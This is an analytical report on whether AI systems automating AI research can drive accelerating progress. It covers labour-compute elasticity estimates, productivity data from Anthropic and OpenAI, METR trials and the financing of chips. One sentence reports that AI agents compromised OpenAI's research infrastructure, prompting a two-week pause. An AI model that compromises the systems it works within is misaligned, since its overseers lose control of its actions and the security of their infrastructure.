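The main estimates point in opposite directions, depending on how compute is measured. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, so labour and compute look like good substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. When compute is measured in near-frontier experiments, the two look like strict complements, where more of one is useless without more of the other. The main estimate of the elasticity of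 substitution is then −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements.

Neither version is clearly right. Adding the size of the largest models to the analysis completely changed the result, which should not have happened if total compute were the correct measure. The first column is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but with different compute prices the elasticity is 0.89, which makes labour and compute weak complements.

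The near-frontier version has a more serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for the ratio of research to training compute, one to three at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure for the same company and year that has experiments using nine times as much compute as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time.

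### Other evidence on substitution

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that there is no good estimate of how strongly research labour and compute complement each other, although inputs elsewhere in the economy are often complements. A reader commenting on the post argues from history that labour and compute cannot be strong complements. Compute for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by three or four. If each were nearly useless without the other, one of them should have become a hard limit long ago.

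The comment adds a thought experiment. If a formula implies that unlimited labour would make progress only a few times faster, it implies a similar limit for compute. By that formula, an AI company with its present staff but only an abacus could make its research only about four times faster by switching to modern chips. That is absurd, so the formula must be wrong, at least over such large changes.

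In his reply, Davidson accepts the argument against the simple formula and raises his lower bound for the elasticity to about 0.83. With equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour could then multiply research effort by up to 32, compared with 2 at an elasticity of 0.5. He considers the argument weaker if progress depends on near-frontier experiments. These experiments need more compute as models grow, so their number may not have grown with the supply of chips.

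Forethought points out that better algorithms could relieve the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. The benefit again depends on the size of the experiments. If researchers keep testing models of a fixed capability, doubling efficiency lets them run twice as many tests. In the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, it brings no relief, because the same improvement also makes the largest models more advanced, so a useful experiment has to test a more advanced model.

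An experiment inside a company could settle more of this than further analysis of old data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

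### How scarce compute can shift dominance

The elasticity may also change as AI labour grows. Whitfill points out in an online discussion that progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle out if the elasticity fell below 1. This can also happen with a constant elasticity, because each additional AI researcher adds less when the number of experiments is fixed.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.25 and the software loop would dominate without a shortage of compute. AI does all the research labour. Labour N and experimental compute E have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so

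research effort = 2 ÷ (1/N + 1/E).

Let X be N/E, the amount of AI labour relative to experimental compute, in units that make the two equally important when X is 1. If AI labour rises by 1 percent, research effort rises by 1/(1 + X) percent. This fraction is AI labour's share of research output. On the log test, the software loop now contributes 0.5/(1 + X) instead of 0.5, while harder ideas still contribute −0.4. The two cancel when

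0.5/(1 + X) = 0.4, so X = 0.25.

With E fixed, X rises in step with algorithmic efficiency. The table shows what happens as it does.

| X | AI labour's share of research output | Software loop | Harder ideas | Growth rate of efficiency, compared with its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | +0.495 | −0.4 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 91% | +0.455 | −0.4 | 97% |
| 0.25 | 80% | +0.400 | −0.4 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | +0.250 | −0.4 | 91% |
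| 10 | 9% | +0.045 | −0.4 | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | +0.005 | −0.4 | 20% |

The software loop dominates until X reaches 0.25, and the loop that makes ideas harder to find dominates afterwards. This shift happens because scarce compute weakens the link from AI labour to progress, not because the second loop gets stronger. Growth accelerates only mildly before the shift. Between the first and third rows, efficiency improves 25-fold, but its growth rate rises by only about a quarter.

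More chips would postpone the shift. If experimental compute grew as fast as AI labour, X would stay constant and AI labour would keep its share of research output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, which is fast enough for this. But the acceleration would then depend on chip growth as well as the software loop.

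A real company's spending gives a rough idea of where it would fall in the example. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Salaries were 41 percent of that total, so the elasticity of labour would be about 0.41. This corresponds to an X of about 1.4 in the example, well past the shift.

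If labour's share is 41 percent and compute is fixed, the software loop dominates only if r is above 2.4. None of the central estimates of r is that high, although four of the ranges include 2.4. This comparison is too pessimistic for Davidson and Houlden's estimate, which is already reduced to account for limited experimental compute. It would also be too pessimistic if labour and compute were substitutes, because AI labour's share would then grow as AI labour became abundant.

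### Gains that came from larger scale

Growth in computing power may have contributed to past software progress even where nobody counted it as a research input. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language-model training between 2012 and 2023. They first trained small models with and without individual improvements, such as better ways to encode word order or adjust the model during training. Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half.

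When tested together, the savings compounded only in part. Multiplying the individual savings gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the combined changes produced a 7.9-fold gain, about two-thirds of the prediction on a logarithmic scale.

Gundlach and colleagues found larger gains when they compared designs at different scales. They trained transformers, the design behind modern language models, and LSTMs, which transformers largely replaced after 2017. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level. Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023.

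| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | yes |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | no |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale |

For small training runs, the total gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

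When a design's advantage increases with scale, growth in compute can look like algorithmic progress. Suppose developers had settled on one modern design and then only bought more chips. Their efficiency would still appear to grow by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but would not grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer. The LSTM-based growth rate would therefore include progress that came from investment in chips, not from the software loop.

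The effect on r is large. The 2.6-fold gain that did not depend on scale is the source of the 0.09 a year in Tadepalli's average. Using that figure alone and assuming the same growth in staff would put r at about 0.1. Scale-dependent gains also make near-frontier experiments more valuable, because small tests can miss improvements that matter only in large models.

These figures are long extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). The results are also sensitive to how LSTMs scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which produced the 22,000-fold estimate, looked for changes in how performance scales with model size and data and found them negligible. Gundlach and colleagues tested the designs directly, which is stronger evidence that the effect exists but does not establish its size in the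 largest models. Their total also leaves a 6.5-fold gap, which better data might partly explain.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that past gains may have favoured large scales only because budgets were growing. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different algorithms, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent.

The 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 supports this reply. Efficiency at that fixed, now modest level of capability rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2026. That is as fast as Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the largest models, although the GPT-2 figure includes later years and GPT-2 was much larger than the models in their experiments. Efficiency can therefore improve quickly without larger training runs. But the researchers who achieved this could draw on ideas from an industry whose computing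 power kept growing, so the figure does not show how fast they would have progressed if everyone's supply of chips had been fixed.

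## What measurements inside AI companies show

Most historical data on AI research come from years when people did nearly all of it. The data therefore provide little evidence of how improvements in AI capability affect research output, which is now the most important link in the software loop. Evidence about that link comes from controlled trials, company records and staff surveys.

### Controlled trials

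METR ran the best-known trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took about 20 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them about 20 percent of their time.

The slowdown was measured with early 2025 tools and among people who needed little help with their own code, so it is a poor guide to AI companies in late 2026. The gap between what people believed and what was measured is more relevant, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own gains.

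In August 2025 METR started a second trial with more developers and newer tools. Feedbagel's *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data* quotes METR's conclusion that the new data gave "an unreliable signal" of AI's effect. The article also mentions a report that most developers now refuse to code without AI. If the people who gain most from AI avoid a trial that sometimes forbids AI use, the trial understates the gain.

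AI agents have done better on optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a measurable result such as a program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for such a problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. They also warn that agents may quickly run out of improvements they can find, which Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe in an "apple-picking" model. Suppose an agent finds ten improvements overnight and then no more, while a person finds one a week. The person would take ten weeks to catch up, but a company that relied only on the agent would make no further improvements after the first night.

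A contest with a fixed time limit can fail to show this difference. In July 2026, Cunningham, Shetty and others at METR proposed a measure of optimisation ability called the expenditure horizon and applied it to NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. They would ideally like to know how results improve with spending on agents, people and teams of both.

### What the companies report

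Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measurements of their own research.

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approved code that AI wrote | a few percent, January 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code merged per contributor per day, relative to 2021–2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
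| Anthropic | Productivity with AI, by staff's own estimate | 1 without AI | about 4, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used for internal AI coding, relative to six months before | 1 | 100, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Workdays of agent activity per human workday | below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for approved code and supervised work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, which contains the fourfold estimate, and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6, which contains the hundredfold rise.

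If AI and human researchers can replace one another, as in the earlier calculation, the software loop dominates once AI supplies more than 1/r of research labour. If the 26 percent figure is a rough measure of that share, the loop would dominate only if r were above about 3.8, which is higher than any published central estimate. But the figure rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, and it leaves out AI's contribution to work that people supervise closely.

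The hundredfold rise at OpenAI includes a source of growth that must run out, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent. A share that grows a hundredfold must start at 1 percent or less. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, for example, it could grow only tenfold more. After that, the company could expand its AI workforce only with more chips or more efficient models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports the cost of AI use in the company's research organisation at the prices customers pay. At the start of the year, the median member made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median member used more than $600 of AI a day, and the 90th-percentile member used more than $7,000.

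OpenAI also found that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July across tasks of different lengths. But staff still intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

### From code to research output

None of these figures directly measures how much research a company produces. The share of code that AI writes can rise because AI takes over work from people or because it adds code that nobody would otherwise have written. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more each researcher produces when a company merges eight times as much code. He assumed that a line of code was as useful as before and applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the estimate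 would be lower if AI wrote longer or less useful code.

Task success rates don't count the time people spend giving instructions and checking results. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and the person does the task themselves if the agent fails. At a success rate of 25 percent, the average task takes 2.75 hours of human time, so people work only 9 percent faster. At 50 percent it takes 2 hours, so they work 50 percent faster. Doubling the success rate raises the gain more than fivefold. But success rates inside companies cover only tasks researchers chose to give agents, which are probably the ones that suit agents best.

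Time saved can also overstate the value of the extra work. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. According to Clawdbytes (2026), an unofficial summary, the median gain was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. People who work faster may spend part of the saved time on tasks that matter less. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that developers had misjudged their gains in the 2025 trial.

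Anthropic's fourfold figure has the same weakness. Only 16 people answered Anthropic's survey about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and their estimated gains ranged from 30 to 700 percent. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report.

Even an accurate measure of staff productivity does not give the pace of AI progress, which also depends on compute. Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress:

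1. Capability comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.
2. Algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times.
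3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the required speed-up keeps growing. After several months it might be about 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to her result. Other estimates of the productivity gain needed to double progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times and attributes a figure of about 8 times to the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic had said it would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, which implies about 40 times. If METR is right that progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, Anthropic's figure was probably much too high.

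### Fifteen percent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to test whether the software loop can sustain acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In their model, the loop can sustain acceleration only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

1. The returns to research are 1, because they assume that efficiency and research input both triple each year.
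2. Capability rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.72, the base of natural logarithms. Tripling efficiency therefore adds about 7 points. They estimate this from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
3. The research gained from each extra point is unknown, so they calculate how large it must be. The answer is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent per point, compounded continuously.

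Suppose a year of research triples efficiency and raises models' scores by 7 points. Ideas are then harder to find, so tripling efficiency again the next year takes three times as much research. AI supplies that increase by itself only if the 7-point gain triples research output, which means raising it by about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research output by about 15 percent.

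To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume AI had no clear effect on productivity at the start of that period and had raised it fourfold by the end. The gain is then ln(4) ÷ 16, or about 9 percent per point. Productivity would have had to rise nearly 12-fold to reach the threshold. At 9 percent, the software loop has 56 percent of the strength it needs.

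The comparison combines data from different models, since the fourfold estimate is for Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. It also treats productivity as if it were total research output. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of experiments stays fixed, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research output.

### How the result depends on the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time. The growth rates for efficiency come from the estimates in the previous section, and the last column shows the loop's strength as a fraction of the threshold.

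| Change | Research gained per point | Threshold | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| AI already made staff 1.3 times as productive at the start | 7% | 15% | 0.46 |
| Research output only doubled | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Better algorithms raise capability half as much | 9% | 31% | 0.28 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 9% | 18% | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |

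Only the last change puts the loop above the threshold. More generally, the returns to research would have to be at least 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, would be just high enough.

The efficiency figures can be checked against the index. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year. At that rate, capability should rise by about 17 points a year if efficiency triples annually, and by about 25 if it grows tenfold. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's estimate of the trend before Opus 4.5 was 15.5 points a year, which fits tripling much better. Growth since then has been 28.8 points a year, closer to the tenfold case. But research input has also grown faster, so this does not establish that returns have risen.

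AI labour could be one of those faster-growing inputs. Suppose it made up 5 percent of research spending and grew a hundredfold in six months, while other inputs grew at their usual rate. Total research input would rise 2.1-fold over those six months instead of 1.7-fold. If efficiency kept tripling each year, r would fall to 0.73 and the threshold would rise to 21 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain per point without asking staff. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the gain equals the share spent on running AI researchers multiplied by the extra AI labour that one point is worth. Older studies imply that each point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. Even if a third of the research budget went to running AI researchers, each point would add only 5 to 10 percent to research output. The share would have to be at least half for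 the gain to reach 15 percent, and companies do not publish this share.

The index is also an imperfect measure of useful ability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models tried real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two with the highest index scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

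### Whether later data change the result

If each new point brings a larger gain than the last, an average over 16 points understates how strong the loop is now. Cunningham and colleagues expect gains to grow this way, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Anthropic's staff estimates do not yet show such a rise. The estimated productivity gain went from about 2.5-fold with Opus 4.6 to fourfold with Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the two models about 8 points apart on the capability index, so estimated productivity rose 6 percent per point. The informal reports of a 12-fold gain came about half a year later. At 28.8 points a year, capability would have risen by roughly 15 points in that time, which gives 7 percent per point.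 The rate per point has changed little because productivity and the index are both rising quickly. Both calculations rely on small or informal samples, so they are weak evidence against a strengthening link.

METR assessed Anthropic by its pace of progress. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a lower estimate of 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks.

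The interpretation also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos Preview, and no lasting change in pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

Growth on the index can speed up without automated research. Epoch AI found that the best score's growth rate rose by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time companies began to develop reasoning models and rely more on reinforcement learning. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of that earlier acceleration. But the doubling could also have partly human causes, and METR thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

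*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

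A doubling could still come from a loop below the threshold, because a loop at half the threshold strength eventually doubles the growth that comes from more chips, staff and other outside inputs. If AI caused the whole speed-up and the pace has settled, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to a loop at 23% to 67% of the threshold strength in Cunningham and colleagues' model.

If the pace is still rising, the loop could be stronger than that, and even above the threshold. With steady growth in outside inputs, the rate of progress would eventually settle at a higher level if the loop were below the threshold, but would keep rising if it were above. One year of faster growth is too short to show which is happening.

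### Research judgement

The link from capability to research could weaken if AI speeds up everything except decisions about what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. AI has advanced quickly in engineering, which includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. On a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research results, they succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the benchmark 15 months later.

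At OpenAI, people still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work and found that high-level planning remained a very small part of it, even as the use of agents grew in every category. This does not show that AI would plan badly. Staff may keep these decisions because mistakes have serious consequences or because they want to stay in control.

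Tests of AI's research judgement give mixed results. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. They also cite a study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another study that found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Chan and colleagues report that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed.

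Most of these tests concern choices whose results are known fairly quickly, such as the next step in a project. Feedback is slow on larger decisions, such as whether to spend a year on a new architecture, and researchers make few comparable ones. A system could win 64 percent of the small choices and still be poor at the large ones. A win rate also does not measure how much better the chosen option was.

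The speed of recent progress is evidence against a severe bottleneck so far. If researchers really do get ten times as much done, the work that AI does not speed up took at most a tenth of their time before. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check whether METR's reasoning would apply to judgement.

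Judgement may also become more important as other constraints disappear, because more experiments are useful only if someone chooses good ones and interprets them correctly. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. It reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, although its compute had also grown.

### Experiments that could measure the link

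Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises productivity. A company could give some teams a newer model and others an older one, then compare their research output. No team would have to work without AI, which should make people more willing to take part than they were in METR's second trial.

The models would have to differ considerably. Suppose output varies between teams with a standard deviation of about 50 percent, and the experiment uses a 5 percent significance level and needs an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing a 15 percent gain per point from a 9 percent gain would then take nearly 900 teams in each group if the models were one point apart, but about 35 if they were five points apart. Teams also share code and ideas, so the newer model's benefits could spread to the other group and make the measured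 difference too small.

The same researchers suggest varying staff and compute between teams to measure how well labour can replace experiments. A company could add this to the trial by giving each team one of two models and one of two compute budgets, which would show whether better AI still helps when experiments are scarce. If the gain were large with plentiful compute but small with scarce compute, the 9 percent figure would overstate what the software loop can do on a fixed supply of chips.

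Research output is the hardest part to measure. Companies could count the technical advances that enter their main models and record how much compute each one saves. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of advances that AI produces, along with efficiency gains at several scales and spending on people, experiments and AI labour. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reporting mandatory. Clawdbytes says METR recommends surveying managers or dedicated productivity researchers, who may judge an organisation's output better than individuals judge their own.

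Interruptions at companies could also provide evidence, if researchers can separate the effects of compute from those of other changes. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59 percent in the following week, but researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. Because total compute hardly changed, the August restriction is better evidence of how easily researchers can redirect chips than of how much progress depends on them.

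## What the record of money, chips, power and data shows

OpenAI's restriction in August moved chips between projects but barely changed the total. Over several years, though, AI companies' computing power, staff and data have grown manyfold, at great expense. Company accounts and chip sales show how the investment loop turned money into these inputs, and how much of the money came from customers.

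### What revenue covers

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 alone it was about $11.6 billion. *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) reports these figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost triple the figure a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

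The newspaper attributes OpenAI's growth to new models, price cuts and AI agents, and adds that Anthropic's growth has slowed. Some customers may have switched from Anthropic to OpenAI. If so, the loop is stronger for a single company than for the whole industry.

The table compares revenue with operating costs, calculated as revenue plus the operating loss. OpenAI's 2025 figures come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). Its loss for the third quarter of 2026 comes from the Japanese business site GameBusiness.jp (2026).

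| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of operating costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | 38% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | 48% |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.4 billion | $3.0 billion | 11% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | 96% |

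Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge for the rise in value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares. The company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

Customers therefore now pay for nearly all of Anthropic's running costs, but investors had to fund the company first. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than its entire revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (Kanchwala). OpenAI still depends on investors for about half of its costs. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its projections,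 according to *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### What investors pay in advance

AI companies' operating costs understate how much money investors put up in advance. These companies rent most of their chips, so other companies pay for the chips and buildings long before the rent covers them. Much of this money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, their capital spending rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026.

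If OpenAI and Anthropic earned revenue for a full year at the rate of the quarters above, their combined total would be about $86 billion, or 11 percent of the hyperscalers' spending in 2026. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the hyperscalers also build for other customers and for their own products, such as social media recommendation systems.

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for this construction from their established businesses. Epoch AI calculates that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown by about 70 percent a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow has grown by 23 percent a year. On those trends, spending overtook cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Money from older businesses such as online shopping and search advertising is largely an outside input, because it would have come in even if AI had improved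 more slowly.

Outside investors now supply more of the money. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. The five companies issued $121 billion of US bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year between 2020 and 2024, according to Bank of America figures in scenarica's *The Crossover*. AI developers also raise money directly, and OpenAI's March 2026 funding round brought in $122 billion (Your AI Reference, 2026), about nine times its 2025 revenue.

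Lenders have even advanced money against revenue that did not yet exist. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The largest deal works as follows:

1. Investors commit $34.5 billion to a company created for the purpose.
2. That company buys chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
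3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom covers most of any losses on $30 billion of the debt.

Most of the protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the unprotected debt pays 8.5 percent. The difference is partly because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

Some suppliers also invest in the AI companies that buy from them. Almazora reports that Anthropic has received at least $13 billion from Amazon, with as much as $20 billion still to come, and has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Part of a supplier's revenue from an AI company may therefore be its own money coming back. This makes the investment loop look more self-supporting than it is, and means trouble at one company could quickly spread to the others.

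### When expectations fall

According to S&P Global (2026), an investment cycle turns when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. In autumn 2026 investors worried both that returns would fall and that financing costs would rise. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported concern about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. Almazora adds that higher borrowing costs had made investors wary of debt-financed construction.

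A lower share price weakens the investment loop by making capital more expensive. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling 5 percent of itself. If its value halves, it must sell 10 percent to raise the same amount. Borrowing also costs more when lenders lose confidence. If the interest rate on $30 billion of debt rose from 5.75 to 8.5 percent, the borrower would pay about $825 million more each year.

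This part of the loop depends on expectations, so it can react much faster than revenue. Good results increase valuations, which helps companies raise money for more chips, but disappointing results lower valuations and leave less money for the next model.

A fall in share prices takes longer to affect computing power, because companies have already signed contracts. Anthropic has $518 billion of compute commitments that it largely cannot cancel (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*), so its chips would keep arriving for some time after a fall. But if revenue fell short, the fixed payments would leave less for staff and other spending. The autumn fall shows how the loop can weaken, but it is too recent to show up in chip deliveries and is not evidence that progress has slowed.

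People in the industry disagree about whether money is already the main limit. In August, before the fall, Epoch AI argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate constraint. The Information, reporting on a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, named capital as the main bottleneck. These three companies need capital to buy the chips they rent out, and may run short of it sooner than a developer whose suppliers guarantee its debts.

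### From spending to computing power

The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a newer estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The estimates are compatible because total computing power is a stock and sales are the flow into it. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will gradually slow to the same rate. Sales growth shows signs of having slowed further, but Epoch AI says these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

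Spending has contributed more to this growth than better chips have. If spending rises by 70 percent a year and each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power, the total computing power bought rises 2.2-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for two-thirds of that increase. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a similar split, with 1.65-fold yearly growth from more chips and 1.35-fold from better ones. Human engineers did much of the work of improving chips, so AI's contribution through the chip-technology loop must be smaller than the remaining third.

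The balancing loop through chip prices is also visible. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A company that spent 70 percent more on renting chips after that increase would get only 31 percent more computing time.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. This was possible because OpenAI started with a small share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. Continued fourfold growth would then require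 AI infrastructure spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Training compute for leading language models has grown even faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Longer training runs account for a factor of about 1.4, and the remaining factor of 3.6 is close to the growth in chips. For economic reasons, training runs cannot keep getting longer, so growth in training compute will probably slow even if growth in chip supply does not.

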